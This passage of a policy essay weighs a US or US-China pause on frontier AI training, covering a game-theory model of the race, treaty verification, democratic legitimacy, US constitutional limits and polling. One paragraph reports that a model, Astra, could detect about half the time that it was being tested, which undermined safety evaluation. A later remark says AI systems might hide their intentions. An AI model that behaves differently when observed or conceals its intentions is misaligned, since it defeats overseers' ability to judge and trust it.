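These calculations assume that China must never catch up, even briefly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it has to last. He argues that a slightly better model does not win a war by itself. Factories, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances matter too, and China would react to any overwhelming American advantage. If he is right, the United States could tolerate a few months of parity, and a pause could last longer than its lead. If AI instead became powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, Bauschard doubts that the United States could count on controlling it.

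A limited lead is a reason to keep a national pause short, but not a good reason to rule one out. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could today require its companies to slow down, with little preparation. The first option it lists is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

### A race between two states

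Critics of a treaty say that even if two countries would both be better off pausing, each would still do better by racing. Roussel and colleagues test this with a model of two states. Most of the team are philosophers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. Their preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Each state chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, which is a disaster for both. If a state that paused wins, there is no such danger. Four quantities then determine what each state should do:

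- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad the disaster would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
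- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the stronger state can count on winning. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If two evenly matched states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, because precautions slow its rival, but 15% of its victories end in disaster. It therefore expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C passes about 1.6. If the other state is already racing, pausing is worthwhile only when C is above 8.9, because a state that pauses alone usually loses and is still exposed to any disaster its rival causes.

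Four outcomes are possible. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With the same W and σ, the equations give these ranges of C for each outcome:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
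| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Both states become more inclined to pause as their fear of disaster grows. A wider gap between them makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because a leader with a comfortable margin loses little by being careful, while a follower has little hope of winning unless it neglects safety. The human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* behaved in much the same way.

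A smaller prize for winning also makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the minimum C at which evenly matched states can sustain a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The New Indian Express observes that Trump and Bessent talk as if W were 1, the value that leaves the least room for an agreement. If leaders believe that the winner takes everything, they have more reason to race, even if they are wrong.

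More uncertainty has a similar effect. When σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold between evenly matched states again falls to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations one side always wins, so σ measures how much the outcome of the race depends on luck. A state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more.

The model shows that pausing can serve a country's own interests, but it understates what the country would give up. When both states pause in the model, one still wins and gets the full value of superintelligence, with no loss from delay and no danger, which is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. The 15% risk is also a judgement, drawn from surveys of researchers in which the typical estimate for human extinction is nearer 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, evenly matched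 states would need a C of 2.9 before a joint pause could hold.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be nearer than most people assume, because fear of losing control is rising. Their evidence is mostly American and British: open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. They offer little evidence of how China's leaders see the danger, though in Subversion the follower's view is the one that has to change.

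### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a bioweapons ban at the bottom to a full pause at the top. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He recognizes that the upper levels would be hard to reach. The blog post *Silly (2026)* quotes him as expecting a speed limit to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep moving.

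He also wants to keep China behind. The Indian Express reports that he backs restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of another developer's model. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It calls his essay "a Subversion document" because he assumes that China, the follower, will keep racing and tries to hold it back with export controls. In the Leuven model, taking chips away from the follower does not persuade it to pause and, if anything, makes it keener to race because the gap is wider.

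But Amodei's two demands are less contradictory than they look. Even if export controls don't end the race, they make slowing down less dangerous. In January he argued that chip restrictions would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). The table of American and Chinese speeds shows that a longer lead and a slower rival both allow a longer delay. The Leuven equations also support him. If the leader pauses while the follower races, doubling the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the follower's chance of winning from 38% to 8% and the chance of disaster from about 6% to 1%.

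Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that restrains both countries. The threat works only if the United States can lift the pressure once China agrees. This conflicts with using controls to preserve the American lead, because those controls would have to stay in place.

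In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose. This is sensible advice, but softer language would not reassure Beijing much if the chip controls stayed the same.

American chip policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration rejects a slowdown because China might win, but it was willing to sell China chips that could help it catch up. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, and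 Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

By contrast, members of both parties in Congress now want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, Lau and colleagues report. One proposal would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. That would let the United States slow down alone for longer without losing its lead, but it would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

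China Books Review's *Before parity* describes a smaller bargain that would apply whichever country is ahead. When a new model clearly surpasses all earlier ones in a dangerous capability, defenders would get time to repair their systems. The United States would observe this catch-up period now, and China would promise to do the same if its models ever took the lead. China would benefit immediately, because software companies would fix flaws in products that Chinese users also rely on. The period would be far shorter and narrower than a moratorium, but it would set a precedent for the leading country to wait.

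### What each side could check

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact is possible without trust if it sets common warning signs and enforceable brakes. Restraint makes sense for a country only if it is confident that its rival is also restrained. In the Leuven model, two states in Trust need that confidence for a joint pause. A pause would therefore depend heavily on what inspectors could find out.

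The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 shows how much an agreement can depend on what countries are able to detect. It banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Seismographs picked up large underground explosions, but could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes. To settle doubtful cases, the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

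The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. France and China never signed, and China exploded its first bomb above ground in 1964. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders could see might likewise shift the work to whatever it left out.

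Quite a lot of AI development is visible. Only a few companies in the world can make the most advanced chips, so their sales records show roughly who has how many. Satellites can photograph the largest data centres, which have their own power lines and cooling plants, and analysts can estimate how much electricity they use. Smuggling and overseas rental make the chip count less accurate. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced that some foreign cloud companies must verify where its chips are. This should make the count more reliable. Analysts could combine this evidence to estimate an upper limit on the size of a country's biggest training run.

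They could not show what the chips were doing, how good the software was, or how much of a laboratory's research AI agents were carrying out. *Silly* points out that a careful laboratory works behind firewalls on computers with no outside connection, which keeps out foreign inspectors as well as hackers. The New Indian Express says the parties to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would need "a speedometer nobody has built".

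Amodei cites SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for the speed limit. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted several to each missile. Countries that agreed to cap their chips would be similarly tempted to get more out of each one by improving their training methods. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

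His four levels run roughly from the politically easiest to the hardest, but some of the politically easier ones are harder to verify. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the lowest level, may be nearly impossible to verify because a small team could break it in an ordinary laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of it. Such a ban could still be useful, because both governments have their own reasons to keep these weapons away from terrorists. A full pause may be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors would need to establish that nobody was training a large model rather than measure how quickly models were improving.

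Verifying a pause would require inspectors on site. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah, to monitor what left each site. A model can be copied out of a data centre over a network, so AI inspectors would need to see the training process itself, which each country would fear the other might copy. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Embedding them is plausible for American companies, but for China it would mean finding evaluators whom both governments trusted.

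The United States and China could begin this work before either wants a pause. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing very rapid growth in AI capabilities.

### China's reaction and the September agreement

The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Alberto quotes a longer passage in which the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models, and China's foreign ministry asked for an "open, inclusive" approach without "fear-mongering and confrontation".

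Some of the Chinese reaction is propaganda, but the complaint about containment is fair, since Amodei says openly that a slowdown must not let China take the lead. Some American critics agree. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. The reaction is therefore better evidence of how China sees Amodei's plan than of how it would respond to an offer of equal restraint, which nobody has made.

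In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Richard Hanania asks why China isn't already slowing AI research, given how readily its government suppresses things it considers harmful. The government could stop its laboratories without worrying about elections or antitrust suits. Perhaps its leaders think a loss of control is unlikely (a low C in the Leuven model), or worry more about staying behind (a high W). An American pause would not by itself change either.

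A slowdown might suit China. The blog Continuations argues that it would give China more time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports. Companies in both China and the United States could also earn money from their existing models before paying for the next ones. The two governments have already agreed on one limit on AI. In November 2024, The Korea Times notes, they accepted that decisions about nuclear weapons should not pass to AI. Like a pause, that pledge is hard to verify, but neither side gains much by breaking it.

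During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* prints both official statements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

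When the US and Chinese leaders announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, they did not specify when it would start, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

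In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. He also expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to go further and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, but neither the September statements nor Bessent's list covers speed. McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

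A shared method of testing and a habit of reporting accidents would be useful if the American or Chinese government later wanted a pause, because they would help the two sides recognise the same danger and agree on when a model had crossed a threshold. But neither government could use them to check whether data centres in the other country had stopped training.

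## Who has the right to stop a technology in a democracy?

People who call a pause undemocratic may be making different complaints. Some object that a few experts or executives would decide for everyone. Others think even an elected majority has no right to tell people what they may investigate or build. Still others fear that governments could enforce a pause only by watching their citizens more closely than a free society should allow.

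Some people object to letting experts stop a technology, while others object to letting a majority do so. A vote in Congress would answer the first objection, but not the view that research is none of Congress's business. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) takes that view, and favors safer systems "without letting governments dictate how fast innovators can work".

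The complaint about experts has some merit. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants the "we" in such appeals to include the public. She designs citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations.

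*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reviews several theories of what makes political authority legitimate. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Daniel Viehoff argues that knowing more does not give a person the right to rule, even if we fully trust their knowledge. Hélène Landemore thinks a varied group deliberating together can reach better answers than the best individual experts. Joseph Raz is more favourable to experts, since he thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On his view, a regulator that understood AI much better than the public might have authority over dangerous training. But the public would still need a way to judge the regulator and replace it if it did badly.

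The same complaint applies to the companies building AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that nobody voted for machines that could replace people, and that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build them at all. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided how to use their answers.

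Requiring majority approval for new technologies goes too far as a general rule. Nobody voted for the bicycle or the spreadsheet, and a society in which inventors needed majority support would not be very free. People normally need permission only for activities that endanger others.

### Harm and consent

The classic version of this rule, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public was enough to take an activity out of the sphere of liberty, even if no harm had happened yet.

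Mill's principle supports some reasons for a pause and rules out others. It supports pausing models that might help strangers make a biological weapon, because they clearly put others at risk. Mill accepted that competition hurts the losers, but he thought they had no right to be spared unless the winners had used fraud, treachery or force. A pause meant to protect workers from losing their jobs to cheaper competitors would therefore need some other justification.

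It is hard to show that the risk from AI is "definite", because estimates of it are judgements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. The New Indian Express cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when the stakes are irreversible we should give more weight to the bad forecast. It then objects that a large enough harm would justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones estimating the harm. This is a good objection to relying on campaigners' figures. It is weaker when the estimate comes from someone the pause would restrain, such as Amodei, whom Scher and colleagues quote as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

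A company that believes AI could cause a catastrophe but keeps developing it is exposing billions of people to a danger they have not accepted. Defenders of a pause call that undemocratic in itself. But it would be impossible to get everyone's consent to every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and a pause would also impose a risk on patients who might have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. Someone therefore has to choose between the two risks without everyone's consent. A legislature has a better claim than a company to make that choice, because both the patients and the people who fear a catastrophe can vote against its members.

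Legislatures often forbid the use of a technology until regulators approve it. In the United States, a federal agency must approve a nuclear reactor before it runs, a new medicine before it is sold and a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Nuclear regulators can also refuse permission to start building a plant. A pause on AI training would be more unusual because the dangerous model might not exist yet, but legislatures already let regulators stop other activities before anyone gets hurt.

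Letting AI development continue is also a decision. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could change from a toy into "a country of geniuses" in that time. If voters decide only after the systems exist, they have lost one of their options. His September essay lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. This is a democratic argument for a short pause, though it works only if legislators use the time.

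### People who cannot vote on it

According to the principle of all affected interests, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is hard to apply. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, or even which options are on the agenda. Taken literally, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

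Frontier AI is one of the few cases in which that result is not absurd. An AI built in California could hurt people in Kenya if it escaped human control, or save them by helping to find a cure. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that promote artificial general intelligence and finds that they present poor people in developing countries as the most prominent beneficiaries. Those people have no say in which risks are acceptable.

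Mill's principle gives foreigners a narrower claim, the right to object when another country endangers them. International law has recognised a similar right since 1941, when the Trail Smelter arbitration held Canada responsible for damage to land in the United States caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. But a country that declines to invent something does not harm its neighbours in Mill's sense, even if they would have liked to buy it. The United States could therefore pause AI development in its own laboratories without other countries' consent.

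A democracy would have a much weaker right to stop AI development in other countries. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. Other countries would be offered security and access to computing if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused. The New Indian Express, which ranks India third in AI, complains on India's behalf that every measure to slow China also slows everyone else. If the danger is real, the United States and China may be justified in protecting themselves, but they couldn't claim that India had agreed.

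Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. This game has the same structure as Trust in the Leuven model. They argue that evaluators hired by the laboratories cannot assure a rival government that the other side will hold back.

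Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had made a similar proposal and said such an assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first topic. An assembly could tell governments what ordinary people in many countries would accept after hearing the evidence. It is less clear that the assembly could reassure a rival, because its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, and members from authoritarian states might not feel free to disagree with their governments.

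Future people can't join any assembly. They would lose everything in an extinction, though philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can be wronged. Derek Parfit showed that large policies change which people are born, so hardly anyone in the distant future could say that a pause, or the lack of one, had left them personally worse off. Children are a simpler case because they are already alive. They cannot vote, and they will live with the results for longer than the voters will. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it held that the country's climate law threatened young people's future freedom by leaving too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030.

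Concern for people who cannot vote is a reason to prefer choices that they can later reverse. A later parliament can lift a pause but cannot undo a catastrophe. However, a pause also does irreversible harm if people die waiting for a cure that it delayed.

### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution limits what a majority in Congress can stop. Americans who opposed a pause law would probably first cite the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

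In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence to publish the program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code, which programmers can read, was a form of expression, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs). Supporters of open software often say the case settled that code is speech.

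The court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that the ruling is not binding and that it concerned software used in academic research. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People can learn an idea by reading an algorithm, while the weights mostly tell a computer what to do.

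A cap on training compute is easier to defend than a ban on publishing, because it limits how much computing a company does, not what anyone says. Opponents could still argue that it rations the means of producing speech, and could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A judge might answer that the tax singled out the press, while a compute cap would apply to a model for designing proteins as well as to a chatbot.

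Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models, even if models count as speech, as long as the system has proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect the film.

Restrictions on research would be harder to defend in court. If the government made AI findings secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with some nuclear research, it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A paper on training models more efficiently would pose a much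 less direct threat to life than a bomb design, so a general ban on such papers would probably fail.

Companies might also claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value argued that the state had taken them, and the Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). In 2002 it held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts usually weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A one-year pause on training would leave companies free to earn money from existing models in the same data centres, so their claim looks weak. It would be much stronger if the government seized their chips.

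Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic and political importance. An agency that stretched an old consumer protection law to halt frontier training would therefore almost certainly lose in court. Congress would have to pass a new law that gave the agency a principle to follow.

Congress may not leave the decision to the industry either. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let trade associations draft codes of fair competition, which became binding once the president approved them. A year later it rejected a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the company only advised and a federal agency made the decisions. Private evaluators could probably advise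 on an AI pause too, but a public official would have to order the pause.

Mark and Scher note that the procedures that protect companies from arbitrary rules take time, so an agency might finish its rule after the models it was written for are outdated. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the main standard into the statute and letting the agency adjust only the technical thresholds.

### Companies that set their own pace

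Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere and that his three steps could be good ideas. He objects that the industry would be regulating itself, with rules it could revise when they became inconvenient. He points out that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay selling shares.

Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators would lack power and independence. Bank supervisors can influence a bank because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines, whereas the evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would sooner or later apply for one. If funders who had invested in Anthropic paid them as much as its employees, the evaluators would hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen,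 the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere cites a different precedent. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* describes how, in 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. These firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave their highest rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. This complicates Karpf's remedy, because government backing was not enough while the evaluators were paid by the companies they evaluated.

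Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Amodei doesn't claim the final say either. Obsolete quotes him telling CBS that he would favour "some kind of joint governance" of the technology by several elected governments, though he thought it would take years.

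None of this shows that a company needs permission to stop. A laboratory that halts its own training deprives only the customers who hoped for a better model. Karpf and Gomez object instead to treating companies' promises as a substitute for public rules.

Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI was free to pause, but the public had no way to make it extend the pause until the testers were satisfied.

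The four forms of pause therefore differ a good deal in legitimacy.

| Form of pause | Who decides | Who can end it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Its owners and managers | The same people, at any time | The public cannot rely on it |
| Rivals agree to stop | Executives of several companies | The same executives | It affects everyone, but only the companies have a say |
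| National law | Elected representatives | A later legislature, or a court | Foreigners have no vote |
| Treaty | Governments, some of them unelected | A government that withdraws | Voters in one country cannot change the terms |

A national law has the strongest claim to stop a technology, and an agreement among rivals has the weakest, since it can affect the public as much as a law does without anyone having voted for it. A treaty can have some of a law's legitimacy if each country's legislature approves it. The Blaze worries that a multinational body could impose foreign limits on AI output. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court held that no treaty can free the US government from the Constitution, so the government could not enforce such limits at home if they violated the First Amendment. American companies would still have to obey foreign rules when they sold abroad.

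### Would a pause need a police state?

Matthew Barnett, who warned that temporary bans can become permanent, also made the most developed version of the surveillance objection, directed at a worldwide pause with no end date. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would use laws with no fixed expiry to delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett argues that countries would have an incentive to cheat. Governments have tried for decades to get rid of tax havens and failed, because a small country can get rich by undercutting the rest. A country that built advanced AI while others abstained might gain far more. Cheating would also get easier every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, their price would be back where it started within about a decade. Better algorithms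 also reduce the amount of computing needed, and researchers can find them with little equipment. Enforcement would therefore expand from a few giant data centres to ordinary computers and private research. Barnett concludes that only something like a global police state could keep the pause going for more than a few decades, and that the habits it created might outlast it.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. Inspectors could therefore leave almost every household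 and small business alone.

That would not last, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in five years, and a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take only 10^22. Anyone could then train it without being monitored. The authorities would have to either lower the thresholds, which would bring more people under inspection, or stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk".

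Supporters of a pause reply that unrestrained AI is a greater danger to liberty than a pause, because governments could use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. Amodei shares this worry and warns that an AI could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that freedom is safe without a pause. But a pause would leave existing models in use, and those are already useful to secret police.

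A better reply is that the objection depends on how long the pause lasts. During a pause of a year or two, inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres, which would not be much more intrusive than inspecting chemical plants. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit private factories, and American law requires the government to get a warrant if the owner refuses. Barnett had no firm view on short pauses. He said he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the arguments had shown that one was imminent.

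### Conditions for a legitimate pause

A pause that binds people who disagree with it needs lawful authority, which in the United States means an act of Congress. Voters can remove the members who passed it, and AI companies can challenge it in court. An executive order might be quicker, but the courts would be more likely to strike it down if it rested on a vague old statute. A referendum could add to the law's authority but is not necessary.

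The government should also give its reasons in public. If it justifies the pause by the size of the danger, opponents must be able to examine its estimate of that danger. Some evidence, such as instructions for an attack, will have to stay secret, but legislators and judges can see it in private. The reasons should concern harm to others and not, for example, the share price of a company that asked for the law.

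Any power to stop AI development should be as narrow as the danger allows. Amodei's proposal for a federal power to block the release of models is one example. It limits the power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse, and it calls for protection against political favouritism. A pause on training would need similar limits and would need to state plainly that existing products and small models may continue. Restrictions on publishing research should be a last resort, since they raise the most serious constitutional problems and require the most intrusive enforcement.

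Independent review means that someone other than the companies and the agency running the pause can check whether the pause is still justified. The regulator that employs the evaluators could pay them from public funds or an industry-wide levy. A company that thinks its method is safe should be able to put its case to a judge within weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could help set the limits within which officials may act quickly in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they stayed within them.

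The last condition is an end date or a test for resuming, and it is the hardest to get right. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe within decades, because the system might hide its intentions. The test should therefore not demand proof. A date is simpler, but it may arrive before researchers have learned anything. The most defensible option is probably a short, fixed pause that ends unless the legislature votes to renew it, with a test that lets individual developers resume earlier.

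Even that would not guarantee that the pause ends. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A pause law could make a permanent extension less likely by requiring the government to publish, before each vote, what researchers had learned about the danger during the previous term. It could also forbid legislative leaders from attaching the renewal to a budget or another bill that members would find hard to reject, though a later Congress could repeal that rule too.

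## What do voters want, and what have legislators proposed?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they don't necessarily want a pause. In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Someone who gives that answer might want a moratorium on training, a few safety rules, or just fewer chatbots at work.

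CBS News and YouGov came closer to asking about a pause when they interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, a few days after Amodei's first essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents generally wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were long enough to give up part of it. Otherwise, it would be hard to do both.

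Stopping AI completely is also much more drastic than what most advocates of a pause propose. These polls did not measure whether a one-year halt to training above some level of computing power, with existing products left on sale, would be much more popular.

### How the wording moves the answer

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach, had YouGov ask 1,001 Americans whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. They preferred slowing it down by 72% to 8%, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AP-NORC question also offered a middle answer, which more than a quarter of people chose. That may partly explain why the 2026 figure is lower, even though AI has become more alarming since 2023.

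Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. About eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Support for speed was higher than the 8% in the 2023 poll, probably as much because respondents had to choose a side as because the question mentioned China. A fifth of the 2023 sample picked neither side, whereas the two answers in the Fox News poll add up to about 100%. The same is true of the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 23% chose speed when the question set it against avoiding mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The other 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

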